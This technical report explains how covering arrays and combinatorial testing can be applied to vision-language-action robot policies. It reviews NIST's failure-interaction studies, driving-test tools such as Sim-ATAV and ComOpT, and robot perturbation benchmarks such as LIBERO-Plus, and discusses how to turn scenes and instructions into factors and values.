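# Covering arrays for testing robot policies across scenes and instructions

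## Robot policies, factors and covering arrays

A covering array is a short list of tests in which every combination of values of any t factors appears at least once. A factor is something the tester can vary, such as the lighting in a room, and a value is one of its settings, such as dim. The tester picks t, which is usually two or three. Software testers use covering arrays because testing every combination of all the factors takes too long, and because they expect most failures to depend on only a few factors. Researchers have begun to use them on robots controlled by learned models. In *OGAM*, Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) built one from instructions that a person might give to a robot arm in a kitchen.

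The policies this report covers are vision-language-action (VLA) policies. In robotics, a policy is whatever turns observations into actions. Developers make a VLA policy by taking a vision-language model, already trained on images and text from the web, and training it further on robot data until it outputs movements.

### From camera image to movement

Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write a policy as

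π(Aₜ | oₜ), where oₜ = [Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ].

At time t the policy receives an observation oₜ, which has three parts: images Iₜ from one or more cameras, an instruction ℓₜ in words, and the robot's state qₜ. The state describes how the robot is currently positioned. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) gives as examples the poses of the robot's hand and base and the state of its gripper. The policy then produces Aₜ, a "chunk" of several future actions. For a robot arm, each action is usually a target pose for the hand, and a separate controller moves the joints to reach it.

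The cycle then repeats with new images, at a rate that depends on the model. Among the policies that Darwish and colleagues tested, OpenVLA computes a new action every tenth of a second, while π0.5 predicts 50 steps ahead and carries out the first 10 (one second of movement) before taking new images. Over a 20-second attempt, OpenVLA therefore uses new images 200 times, compared with 20 times for π0.5. Since every movement changes the next camera images, a small early error can grow into a large one by the end.

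A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. The tester arranges the scene, gives the instruction and lets the policy run until it finishes the task or runs out of time. In the experiments of Darwish and colleagues, the limit was 200 steps at 10 steps a second, or 20 seconds. The score is success or failure, which is the kind of outcome covering arrays were designed for. It is a coarse measure, however, and Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, object that it oversimplifies and grade on a scale from 0 to 10 instead.

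A policy's high score in one fixed scene does not reliably predict how it will do in another. LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, is the benchmark that developers of VLA policies report most often, and many policies now score above 95% on it. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLA policies while changing one kind of condition at a time. The policy π0 succeeded in 94.2% of the original tests, but in 79.6% with different lighting, 15.8% with a different camera viewpoint, and 6.6% with the arm starting from a different pose. Kadam and Parsa report that in another set of altered LIBERO tests, the success rates of π0 and OpenVLA fell from above 90% to zero when objects were placed slightly away from their training positions.

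### Why nobody tests every condition

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a policy can do the task "put the bowl on the plate", and similar tasks, in an ordinary kitchen. The table lists nine things to vary. Seven follow the kinds of change that Fei and colleagues made; the other two, the target object and the destination, are additions.

| Factor | Number of values | Examples of values |
|---|---|---|
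| Lighting | 4 | normal, dim |
| Camera pose | 4 | original, shifted to the left |
| Table texture | 4 | wood, marble |
| Distractor objects | 4 | none, three extra objects |
| Object pose | 4 | usual spot, moved toward the edge |
| Arm starting pose | 4 | usual, raised |
| Target object | 6 | bowl, mug |
| Destination | 5 | plate, tray |
| Phrasing | 5 | "put the bowl on the plate", "set the bowl down on the plate" |

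Multiplying the values in the middle column gives 4⁶ × 6 × 5 × 5 = 614,400 different tests. At 20 seconds each, one simulator running day and night would take about 142 days to run them all.

A real robot is much slower because somebody has to prepare each attempt. According to *X2Real* (2026), a single trial often involves setting up the scene by hand, resetting it afterwards, watching for safety and judging whether the robot succeeded. In *ScaleEvals*, Sandhu, Sick and colleagues (2026) measured 14.8 rollouts an hour for a robot station that people reset by hand. At that rate, the full set would take about 4.7 years of nonstop testing. Their automated system reached 23.0 an hour, which would cut the time to about three years, but it skips the resets, so each rollout begins in whatever state the last one left. A tester who needs the bowl in a particular spot under a particular light therefore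 can't count on that speed.

A hundred simulators running in parallel would finish 614,400 tests in a day and a half. But four values per factor describe a kitchen only crudely, and using ten values for each of the six scene and robot factors would raise the total to 150 million tests, or about 95 years on one simulator. Adding a tenth factor multiplies the total again. For example, Fei and colleagues also vary the noise in the camera image, which the table leaves out, and four levels of noise would turn 614,400 tests into nearly 2.5 million. All of these figures assume one attempt per test.

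Hardware studies are far smaller by comparison. Liao and colleagues estimate that they typically run fewer than 15 rollouts per task. Their own experiments ran more than 700 rollouts for each of three tasks but varied only three factors: the object's position on an 11 by 11 grid, three table heights and three camera viewpoints.

So testers have to choose, and they usually draw conditions at random or change one thing at a time from a standard scene. Changing one thing at a time can never reveal a failure that needs two changes together. Random draws may reveal it, but they don't guarantee that every pair of conditions comes up, whereas a covering array does.

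### Factors, values and combinations

The factor model is the list of chosen factors, their values, and the rules for which values may occur together. A test has one value for every factor. In the running example, one test might combine dim light, the original camera, a wooden table, no distractors, the bowl in its usual spot, the arm raised, the bowl as target, the plate as destination, and the first phrasing. The rules exclude combinations that make no sense, such as "put the plate on the plate" if the tester adds the plate to the list of target objects.

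A t-way combination is a choice of values for t of the factors. "Dim light and arm raised" is a two-way combination, or pair, and "dim light, arm raised and marble table" is a three-way one. For k factors with v values each, NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the number of t-way combinations as C(k, t) × vᵗ, where C(k, t) is the number of ways to pick t factors out of k and vᵗ is the number of ways to set them.

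The factors in the running example have different numbers of values, so we count the two-way combinations for each pair of factors and add them up. The total is 709, far fewer than 614,400. Nine factors form 36 pairs, so each test covers 36 two-way combinations at once, which is the whole source of the saving.

A covering array of strength t is a list of tests in which every allowed t-way combination of factor values appears at least once. Each row is a test and each column a factor. Colbourn (2004), in *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays*, writes it as CA(N; t, k, v), where N is the number of rows, k the number of factors and v the number of values per factor. When factors have different numbers of values, as they nearly always do in practice, the array is called mixed-level and written MCA, with the number of values listed for each factor. At strength two, the running example needs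 an MCA(N; 2, 9, (4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 6, 5, 5)). The tester wants N to be as small as possible.

Testing at strength two is called pairwise testing. Raising the strength makes the list of tests longer and more thorough, and at t = k the list contains every possible test.

### Four tests in place of eight

The smallest useful case fits on a few lines. Suppose only three factors matter and each has two values:

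- light: normal (0) or dim (1)
- camera: original (0) or shifted (1)
- bowl: usual spot (0) or moved (1)

Testing everything takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rollouts. There are three pairs of factors with four combinations each, so 12 two-way combinations in all. Here is a list of four tests, with the pairs that each one contains:

| Test | Light | Camera | Bowl | Light and camera | Light and bowl | Camera and bowl |
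|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 01 | 01 | 11 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 01 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

Each of the last three columns contains 00, 01, 10 and 11 exactly once. The list therefore covers all 12 pairs and is a CA(4; 2, 3, 2). Three tests would be too few, because light and camera alone have four combinations and each test can include only one of them.

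Suppose the policy fails whenever the light is dim and the camera has shifted, wherever the bowl stands. Test 4 exposes this failure. Testers call "dim light and shifted camera" a failure-triggering combination, meaning a minimal set of factor values that together make the system fail. Now suppose the policy copes with any two of the changes and fails only when all three occur together. It then passes all four tests despite the fault, because the list doesn't include 111 (dim light, shifted camera and moved bowl). The list also omits 001, 010 and 100, so it has no test in which exactly one factor has changed.

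Combination coverage is the share of allowed t-way combinations that appear in a set of tests. The four rows have a two-way coverage of 12 out of 12, or 100%, and a three-way coverage of 4 out of 8, or 50%. Whether the four missing three-way combinations matter depends on how the policy fails, which cannot be derived from the mathematics. Testers who stop at a low strength are making the few-factor assumption, that nearly every failure needs only a small number of factor values to trigger it.

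The saving is modest with three factors but grows quickly as more are added. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) gives the example of a word processor with ten text effects, such as bold and underline, that can each be on or off. There are 1,024 possible settings, but 13 tests are enough to include every on/off combination of any three effects.

### At least once, or equally often

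Every pair appears exactly once in the four-row list, which is more than a covering array requires. A list in which every t-way combination occurs the same number of times is an orthogonal array. Grömping (2026) points out in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* that every orthogonal array is also a covering array, but not every covering array is an orthogonal array.

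A fourth two-valued factor is enough to separate the two. NIST's introduction to covering arrays gives these five rows:

0000, 0111, 1011, 1101, 1110

Any two columns contain 00, 01, 10 and 11, so this is a covering array of strength two, and the smallest one possible for four such factors. It is not orthogonal, because in the first two columns 11 appears twice and the other pairs once. An orthogonal array would contain each pair equally often, so its number of rows would have to be a multiple of four. Four rows are too few to cover all the pairs, so it would need at least eight.

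Covering arrays grew out of the design of experiments, the methods for planning trials that the statistician Ronald Fisher and others developed in the 1920s to improve farming. Kacker, Kuhn and colleagues (2012) recount in *Combinatorial Testing for Software Used in Metrology* how the engineer Genichi Taguchi inspired software testers in the 1980s to use orthogonal arrays as ready-made lists of tests. Orthogonal arrays include each combination equally often, but in 1987 Keizo Tatsumi observed that software tests only need to include each one at least once.

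Dropping the balance saves the most tests when factors have mismatched numbers of values. *Implementing arrays for fault detection in R software* (Grömping, 2024) compares designs for six factors with 2, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 values. The full set has 3,360 tests. The orthogonal array has 1,680, because its number of rows must be divisible by the number of value combinations for every pair of factors. A covering array needs 56, enough to pair each of the 7 values of one factor with each of the 8 values of another. By the same arithmetic, an orthogonal array of strength two for the nine factors in the bowl and plate example would need at least 1,200 rows, while a covering array would need at least 30, one for each combination of target object and destination.

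Field trials used balanced designs because their results are noisy, and repeating every combination equally often allows a fair comparison of averages. Software testers could give up this balance because the same test on the same program gives the same result every time, an assumption Grömping makes explicitly. A physical robot adds sensor noise, varying contact between objects and control delays, so the same row of a covering array may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

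## Where the few-factor assumption comes from, and how driving tests use it

The few-factor assumption comes from work at NIST between 1999 and 2004, when researchers read hundreds of software failure reports and counted how many conditions had to hold at once for each failure to occur. Pairwise testing was already popular, but according to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, nobody had yet looked at how many failures need three or more conditions. Researchers who test self-driving cars later adopted combinatorial testing and the failure counts behind it, and applied them to cars that use neural networks to recognise vehicles and pedestrians.

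### Counting conditions in failure reports

The count started with medical devices. In *Software Quality Lessons from Medical Device Failure Data*, Wallace and Kuhn (1999) analysed 342 software failures that had led manufacturers to recall products, such as insulin pumps and cardiac monitors, between 1983 and 1997. In *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software* (2001), they asked what a tester would have had to try to catch each failure. Only 109 of the reports had enough detail to answer this. Many of the others gave the cause only as "software error".

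Some failures depended on just one value. A carbon dioxide alarm, for example, let the user choose a setting above its upper limit without sounding. Others depended on two. A ventilator could fail when its altitude adjustment was set to 0 metres and the flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. Only three of the 109 failures needed more than two. The most complicated needed four conditions: a pump had given a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, nobody had changed the pump's time, and the battery was charged. Wallace and Kuhn wrote that pairwise tests could have caught 98% of the failures. Later NIST papers give 97%, which matches 106 out of 109.

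Kuhn and Reilly (2002), in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, studied public bug reports from two open-source programs. They read 194 reports on the Mozilla web browser, all those that developers had marked as critical, fixed and verified, and 171 on the Apache web server. One browser report described a "subscribe" window that stayed blank until the user typed a search term. Kuhn and Reilly counted one condition for this bug, because opening the window was enough to trigger it.

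In the last study, *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo went through 329 error reports from the development of a large system at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The system was built to collect and store scientific data.

The shares in the table are cumulative, so the two-factor row also includes failures that need only one factor. The browser and server figures are from Kuhn and Reilly, and the other two columns are from the 2010 guide by Kuhn and colleagues.

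| Factors needed, at most | Medical devices (109 reports) | Web browser (194) | Web server (171) | NASA database (329) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 28.6% | 41.7% | 68% |
| 2 | 97% | 76.1% | 70.3% | 93% |
| 3 | 99% | 95.0% | 89.3% | 98% |
| 4 | 100% | 97.2% | 96.4% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 99.4% | 96.4% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

No failure needed more than six factors to trigger it. Testing only pairs of factors would have caught nearly all the medical device failures but missed about three in ten of the server failures.

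Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo had expected failures in finished products to need rarer combinations than failures in development, because testing should already have removed the easy ones. But the medical devices, which were the finished products, had the highest share of failures that pairwise tests could have caught. Some famous failures were also simple. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after its horizontal velocity exceeded that of the older Ariane 4, and a zero in one database field disabled the warship USS Yorktown.

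NIST continued to collect failure data. In network security software, Kuhn and colleagues found that one factor explained 17% of failures, two explained 62%, and five explained all of them. Among 3,045 vulnerabilities that let an attacker make a system unavailable, 93% needed one factor and none needed more than three. By 2019, Kuhn, Simos and Kacker could present ten data sets in *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems*, and no failure in them involved more than six factors. Most failures involve one or two factors, and progressively fewer involve three or more, a pattern NIST calls the interaction rule. NIST's *Our Research Program* now cites thousands of failure reports as evidence.

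### How much the counts can support

For the four systems in the table, the researchers got these percentages by reading reports and counting the conditions involved in each failure, not by running covering arrays. "97% at strength two" means that 97% of the known failures involved at most two conditions. A pairwise array would have exposed those failures only if the tester had also listed the right factors and values.

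A bigger problem is that a failure gets into a bug database only after somebody runs into it. Suppose every factor has four equally common values. A failure that needs two particular values will occur in one use out of 16, while a failure that needs six will occur in one out of 4,096, and whoever encounters it may never reproduce it. The databases therefore over-represent failures that involve few factors. Kuhn and Reilly themselves note that the bug reports don't record how thoroughly anyone had tested the software, so the easier bugs may have been found first.

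The counts also err in both directions. Apache users often reported a whole list of configuration settings when perhaps only one or two mattered, which makes the number of factors look too high. Mozilla reports often named the function that crashed, and if that function set several conditions itself, the true number was higher than the one recorded. Nobody knows how many conditions lay behind the 233 medical device failures that Wallace and Kuhn had to leave out.

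One experiment used deliberate faults, which avoids the bias toward failures that somebody happened to encounter. Researchers at Siemens had written 41 faulty versions of a 12-input module from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Kuhn and colleagues reported in 2008 that pairwise tests caught 53% of these faults, three-way tests 74%, four-way tests 89% and five-way tests all of them. The faults were invented and came from one module, so the percentages don't carry over to other software. Still, pairs did much worse here than in any of the four columns above, and five factors were again enough.

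The early case closest to a robot is the Remote Agent, a program that planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe without human help. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo recount that tests of all pairs found over 80% of the bugs that affected whether the planner reached a correct plan, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. The Remote Agent was an expert system, which follows rules written by people, and none of the software in the NIST table was a learned policy either.

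### The guarantee and its premises

The NIST counts matter because they supply one premise of an argument. If the argument holds, a short list of tests can do the work of a complete one. It needs four premises:

- Determinism: the same test always gives the same result.
- Few factors: every failing test contains a combination of at most t values that makes the system fail in every test where it occurs.
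- Representative values: if the system succeeds with a listed value, it also succeeds with all the real values which that one stands for.
- Judgement: the tester can tell success from failure in every test.

Now suppose that a system passes every test in a covering array of strength t but would fail some other allowed test, X. By the few-factors premise, X contains a failure-triggering combination of at most t values. If that combination has fewer than t values, we can add other values from X to reach t. The resulting t-way combination is allowed because X is allowed, and the array includes every allowed t-way combination, so some row contains it. That row contains the trigger, so by determinism it fails every time it is run, and the tester would have noticed. But the system passed every row, so X cannot exist. By the premise of representative values, this result extends from the listed values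 to the real ones.

The conclusion covers only the factor model. A tester who never lists a worn gripper as a factor learns nothing about worn grippers.

The few-factor assumption is stricter than it looks, because it requires that a bad combination cause failure whatever the values of the other factors. Suppose a robot fails in dim light when the camera has shifted, except on a white table, where the bowl stands out. The failure then depends on three factors: lighting, camera position and table color. A pairwise array might combine dim light with a shifted camera only in a row with a white table, and the robot would pass.

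Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo concede that nobody can know the right value of t in advance, and suggest choosing it from the record of similar systems. If a long history of failures in one type of application never involved more than four factors, they would test all five-way combinations. For robot policies, this requires a history of robot failures that records how many factors each one involved, and a web browser's failure history is a poor substitute.

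Representative values are a problem in ordinary software too. Most inputs are continuous or have a very large range, so testers divide them into classes and try one value from each. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo think this is often reasonable, but they call the result "pseudoexhaustive" rather than effectively exhaustive. Robot scenes have many such inputs. "Dim" covers a range of brightness levels, and an object's "usual spot" covers many positions a few millimetres apart.

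Judging the results can be the hardest part of testing software. A tester with 1,000 sets of inputs needs to know the correct output for each, which Kuhn and colleagues call the most glaring of the practical problems in their 2008 article. Judging is easier for robot testers, since anyone can see whether the bowl is on the plate.

Determinism is the premise that most obviously fits robots poorly, because some policies choose their actions partly at random and no two real rollouts are identical. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also exclude software whose behaviour depends on complex sequences of events, and a rollout is a long sequence of this kind. This doesn't weaken the argument in a fully deterministic simulator, where the starting conditions fix everything that follows, but on a physical robot the same starting conditions can lead to different rollouts.

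### Why code fails this way, and why a learned policy may not

The ventilator failure shows how a fault in code can depend on only two settings. In slides published by NASA (2012), the program checks whether the altitude adjustment is zero and, if it is, later checks whether the volume is below 2.2. It reaches the faulty lines only if both conditions hold. A ventilator may have dozens of other settings, but none of them affects whether those lines run, so any test that meets both conditions triggers the failure.

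Most checks in real code are even simpler. Kuhn and colleagues looked at 7,685 "if" and "while" conditions in the software of five airborne systems. Of these, 74.1% used one variable, 19.6% used two and 4.5% used three. Only 50 used more than four, and one used 19. The cumulative shares for one, two and three variables are 74%, 94% and 98%, close to the 68%, 93% and 98% for failures in the NASA database.

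The other systems needed more factors than this. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that testing and use remove the one-factor faults first, so the remaining ones are harder to trigger. Kacker and Kuhn model this in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*, starting from the number of variables in branch conditions and the share of t-way combinations already tested. Nesting also adds factors, since a fault inside three nested checks needs three values even if each check uses only one variable.

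A neural network passes the whole image through layers of weighted sums and has no line of code that runs only when the light is dim. Anything that changes the image can therefore shift the output slightly, and the shifts can add up. In an invented example, nine things in a kitchen can each be normal or changed, and each change moves the robot's hand 5 millimetres further off target in the same direction. The grasp fails once the hand is more than 30 millimetres off, which takes at least seven changes. Of the 2⁹ = 512 possible scenes, 46 fail.

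A pairwise array of six tests can miss all 46. Suppose test 1 is the normal scene and each factor changes in three of the other five tests, with a different set of three for each factor. Any two of these sets share at least one test, and each has a test that the other lacks. Together with test 1, where nothing changes, this gives every pair of factors all four combinations. Each of the five tests belongs to six of the ten possible sets of three, so no test contains more than six changes, and the robot passes every test. To be sure of catching the fault, the tester would need an array of strength seven.

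Real policies need not fail like this. In tests by Fei and colleagues, changing one factor, the camera viewpoint, was enough to make π0 fail most of the time. But that result depends on the policy and its training, whereas the structure of branching code gives a reason to expect failures that need few factors. Only experiments can show whether a learned policy's remaining failures also need few factors, starting with robot tests that change two conditions together.

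### Sim-ATAV: combinations that confuse a car's vision

Driving researchers faced the same question earlier, since their cars had begun to rely on neural networks for vision. In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) built a test system called Sim-ATAV. They justified covering arrays partly by citing the finding that combinations of two to four inputs reveal more than 90% of software failures. They also argued that a network's training data or structure might make it sensitive to particular combinations of objects' properties.

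In their simulation, a car drives down a one-way street lined with vehicles while a pedestrian crosses in front of it. A neural network, SqueezeDet, finds vehicles and people in the camera image. A simple hand-written controller estimates whether a collision is coming and then brakes or steers. A VLA policy, by contrast, learns the whole mapping from image to movement.

Sixteen factors describe the scene. The five vehicles each have five possible colours and five possible models, and the pedestrian's shirt and trousers each have five possible colours. Fog is present or absent. The other three factors are continuous: the starting positions of the car and of one other vehicle, and the pedestrian's walking speed. Tuncali and colleagues gave each continuous factor four values for the array. This makes 5¹² × 2 × 4³ combinations, or about 31 billion. The pairwise array covers all 2,562 pairs of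 values in 47 tests.

The controller was so simple that crashes were easy to find. The researchers therefore looked for borderline cases, in which the car only just hits something or only just misses it, because these are more useful to designers. They scored each simulation by how far it was from that boundary and compared three methods, giving each a budget of 200 simulations and repeating it 20 times:

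- choosing all the values at random
- running the 47 array tests, then keeping the colours, models and fog of the most promising ones and trying random positions and speeds
- doing the same, but with simulated annealing, a search method that uses earlier scores to choose the next positions and speeds

On average, the array with simulated annealing came closest to the boundary, followed by the array with random positions and speeds. The combined method worked well in this scene, but the comparison doesn't show how much the array contributed, because both array methods also concentrated their remaining simulations on the best scenes found so far, and the purely random method did not. Starting from 47 random scenes and then searching around the best of them would have separated the two effects.

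One pair of simulations shows that the four values an array used for each continuous factor did not represent all the others. In the array test, the network failed to detect a white vehicle ahead, but the car steered away in time and passed. The researchers then kept the colours and models the same and let the search adjust the positions and speed, and the car ran into the back of the white vehicle. Because the car had steered away in the first run, a tester who recorded only collisions would have missed the fault in the vision system.

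*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) added lidar and radar and examined more closely what confused the vision network. The paper tested the network on the same street, with every position unchanged, but varied the vehicle type, the vehicle colour and the colour of the pedestrian's trousers. With a blue car and blue trousers, the network found both the car and the pedestrian. When both were white, it missed the car. With a different type of vehicle and the same white colouring, it found the car but missed the pedestrian.

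The failure to detect the first car depended on at least two factors, the car's type and some white in the scene, so "the network misses white cars" would be the wrong diagnosis. Because the car and the trousers changed colour together, the images don't show whether the failure needed two factors or all three. They show that a learned vision system can have failures of this sort, but not how common they are.

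The 2019 paper also addresses how to judge each test. It defines requirements precisely enough for a computer to check, for example that a sensor must detect a visible object within a set time, or that a collision must not follow soon after a sensor error. Under the detection requirement, a missed vehicle can count as a failure even if the car avoids it. "Never collide" is too strict a requirement, because a search that controls the other road users can create a crash that no driver could avoid.

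### ComOpT: from abstract scenarios to collisions

*ComOpT* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) tested Apollo 6.0, Baidu's driving software, with pairwise combinations. The tool focuses on planning and control. A simulator can supply the positions of other road users directly, bypassing the vision system, so the results are weak evidence about learned perception.

ComOpT begins with a list of categories and rules about which values cannot occur together. In a small example, the weather is sunny, rainy or cloudy, the road is straight or T-shaped, and the car drives straight, turns left or makes a U-turn. A left turn on a straight road is impossible, which leaves 20 pairs of values to cover. If the first scenario is driving straight on a straight road in sunshine, an optimiser picks a second that adds as many new pairs as possible, such as a U-turn at a T-junction in the rain.

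These scenarios are still abstract. To run one, ComOpT finds a suitable place on the map and picks numbers within set ranges, so "cloudy" becomes a cloudiness between 0.3 and 1.0. It then adds a vehicle where it might cause a collision, such as one that brakes sharply ahead of the car. The number of vehicles must stay within the abstract scenario's range.

Li and colleagues generated 15 abstract scenarios and ran each in three versions:

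| Tests | Total | With any problem | With a collision or a dangerously small gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original versions | 45 | 39 | 5 |
| After adding vehicles | 273 | 243 | 130 |

Apollo sometimes failed to make an ordinary right turn because it didn't change lanes first. It also followed other vehicles too closely, kept speeding up and slowing down for no visible reason, and ran red lights. ComOpT won first place in a 2021 testing competition with more than 110 teams.

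Since 39 of 45 tests revealed a problem, most of the problems probably didn't depend on the choice of pairs, and a few ordinary drives might have revealed them too. The dangerous cases are more informative. They made up 11% of the original tests and 48% of those with added vehicles, although both sets came from the same abstract scenarios. A scenario that had passed as safe could therefore contain dangerous versions, and covering more pairs of categories would not have found them. Sim-ATAV had earlier reported the same difficulty with positions and speeds.

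Neither the 2018 Sim-ATAV experiment nor ComOpT produced a table like NIST's. Making one would require changing the values in each failing test back one at a time to find the smallest combination that still causes the failure.

### Driving tests in 2025 and 2026

More recent driving tests use a similar two-step method. According to *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025), testers first use combinatorial methods to cover combinations of value ranges, then draw specific numbers from those ranges, often based on how frequently they occur on real roads. Some testers then group the results to find representative dangerous scenarios.

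*WM-Cov* (2026) uses pairs to measure how thoroughly a set of simulated drives has tested a car. The paper's reason is that driving failures often arise from interactions between context and behaviour. Its categories include the conditions of the drive, what the car did and how it failed. A tester can choose the weather but has to run the simulation to learn how the car will behave, so a covering array cannot guarantee beforehand that the drives will cover pairs involving behaviour or failure.

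*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) fixes the strength at two or three and adds tests at the edges of each range that matters for safety, where testing a single typical value is most likely to give a misleading result. It also treats each test result as random, with some probability of success. A single pass therefore does not prove that a row is safe, and the guarantee's assumption of deterministic results no longer holds.

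## Turning scenes and instructions into factors with values

A covering array guarantees nothing about conditions outside the factor model, so the tester's choice of factors, values and rules matters as much as the array. The images, instructions, robot states and objects a VLA policy handles can vary in hundreds of ways, which the tester has to reduce to a short table like the one for the bowl and the plate. Several research groups have published lists of such variations that can serve as a starting point.

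### Four lists of things to change

Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) offer the broadest list, ★-Gen, in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*. They start from a base task, such as "put carrot on plate", and classify each change to it. A change is visual if it alters the first camera images, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would have to move differently. Many changes fit more than one label. A new tablecloth is only visual, but a carrot in a new spot is both visual and behavioural because the robot has to reach somewhere else. The three labels combine in seven ways, and these seven categories contain 22 "axes" that group similar factors. One axis includes lighting, blur and contrast.

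The labels help a tester interpret a failure. If a policy fails after a purely visual change, it has reacted to something irrelevant, because the movement that worked before would still work. If it fails after a behavioural change, it may lack the new movement.

LIBERO-Plus has seven dimensions, which Fei and colleagues divide into 21 components, though their appendix names 20. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) applies 19 perturbations to 28 simulated tasks: 11 are visual, four change the language, three change object sizes and initial poses, and one applies everything at once. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 22 perturbations, grouped by where the fault enters: the camera image, the instruction, the robot's readings of its own position, its movement commands, or the scene.

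| Input | ★-Gen | LIBERO-Plus | Colosseum V2 | LIBERO-MOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | lighting, blur, textures, camera pose | light colour and direction, highlights, shadows, textures, camera pose, five kinds of blur or fog | light colour, table and background, camera pose | ten faults, such as blur, occlusion and camera shake |
| Objects | colour, pose, size, mass, friction, new objects | target pose, distractors | colour, texture, size, initial pose, distractors | distractors, object dynamics |
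| Language | rewording, indirect references, new goals | three kinds of rewriting | paraphrase, another task's instruction, random words, none | paraphrase, ambiguity, distracting text, typos |
| State and actuation | new arm or gripper | arm starting pose | one arm or two, in separate tasks | wrong or missing position readings, noisy, delayed or dropped commands |

★-Gen has no axis for the arm's starting pose or for delayed commands. Gao and colleagues built it around vision, language and actions, and their formal policy receives only images and an instruction, not the robot's state. Yet changing the starting pose hurt π0 more than any other change on LIBERO-Plus. When Chen and colleagues tested seven policies, the policies kept an average of 48% of their normal success rate under command delays and 39% under errors in the reported position of the robot's hand. Of all 22 perturbations,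 only blocking part of the camera's view did more damage.

LIBERO-MOR doesn't vary table textures, the target's position or the arm's starting pose. Its "joint-state noise" changes the joint readings that the policy receives but doesn't move the arm. Testing both unusual starting poses and wrong readings requires two factors, because a policy may cope with an unusual pose and still fail when the readings are wrong.

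Language has received the least attention. Gao and colleagues compare 15 earlier benchmarks, datasets and policy studies, only three of which tested simple rewording of instructions. Their own benchmark covers 13 of the 22 axes.

### From a list of changes to a list of factors

None of these lists is a factor model yet. Their makers mostly change one thing at a time, so they had little need to say which changes can occur together.

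Colosseum V2's four language perturbations, for example, must be values of a single factor, because a rollout has only one instruction. The original instruction is the fifth value. Each of the other 14 single perturbations is a factor with two values, on and off, so the 18 perturbations become 15 factors.

Some factors also have too many possible values to test them all. Fei and colleagues draw distractors from a set of 416 objects, and textures for walls and scenes from a set of 950. Using all 950 textures as values of one factor is impractical, because a pairwise array would need at least 950 tests for each value of any other factor. The tester has to pick a few textures and hope they represent the rest.

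Other published categories cannot become factors. LIBERO-Plus sorts its tests into five difficulty levels according to how many of four policies solved them. Because these levels depend on policy results, a tester cannot set one before a rollout as they could set the brightness of a lamp. The benchmark's noise levels can serve as values because they have numerical definitions. For example, the standard deviation of its Gaussian blur runs from 1 at the lowest level to 10 at the highest.

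### Cutting camera angles into values

Suppose the camera can move sideways around the table, and the tester picks 0, 20, 40 and 60 degrees to represent the whole range. The policy works at all four angles. But between 44 and 49 degrees, the robot's arm hides the bowl from the camera, and the policy fails.

No array built from these values can reveal the problem, because every test uses an angle at which the policy works. Raising the strength from two to three doesn't help, and neither does running all 614,400 tests. The failure involves only one factor, so it is consistent with the few-factor assumption. The tests miss it because the method also assumes that the chosen values are representative, and these angles aren't.

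The tester needs a value at least every 5 degrees to be certain of hitting any failure region 5 degrees wide. That makes 13 values from 0 to 60 degrees. If the camera's height also gets 13 values, a pairwise array needs at least 13 × 13 = 169 tests to cover those two factors.

Another option, which needs fewer tests, is to treat each value as a range and draw a new angle from it for every test, much as ComOpT did with cloudiness. With four ranges of 20 degrees and a pairwise array of 48 tests, each range comes up about 12 times. The failure region fills a quarter of the range from 40 to 60 degrees, so the chance of hitting it at least once is 1 − 0.75¹², or 97%. If the policy fails at those angles only in dim light, about three tests combine that range with dim light, and the chance drops to 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. The array still guarantees that each pair of ranges appears, but it doesn't guarantee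 that any test will hit the failure region.

The same trade-off occurs in aviation. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) divide the operating conditions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system into bins, with narrower bins for quantities that matter more to safety. They warn that wide bins can hide dangerous gaps, while narrow ones produce too many combinations. A bin counts as covered once a single scenario falls inside it, and they describe this coverage as a prerequisite for correct behaviour, not a guarantee of it.

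Their method works for quantities that have an order or can be given one. For example, testers can turn "time of day" into a range of brightness. Target objects have no such order, because nothing is halfway between a bowl and a mug. A tester can choose objects that differ in size, shape and weight, but cannot use a fixed step such as "every 5 degrees" to show that the selection is fine enough.

The best values also depend on the policy. Chen and colleagues found that the policy OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5%, 28.6% and 2.2% of its normal success rate under mild, medium and strong motion blur, whereas TBD-VLA stayed near 68% at all three levels. Distracting text in the instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT to 0.5% even at the mildest level. All three levels of distracting text are practically the same value for that policy, so a useful list would add a milder one. Before building the array, a tester can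 find where a policy's success rate drops by running a few trials that vary one factor at a time.

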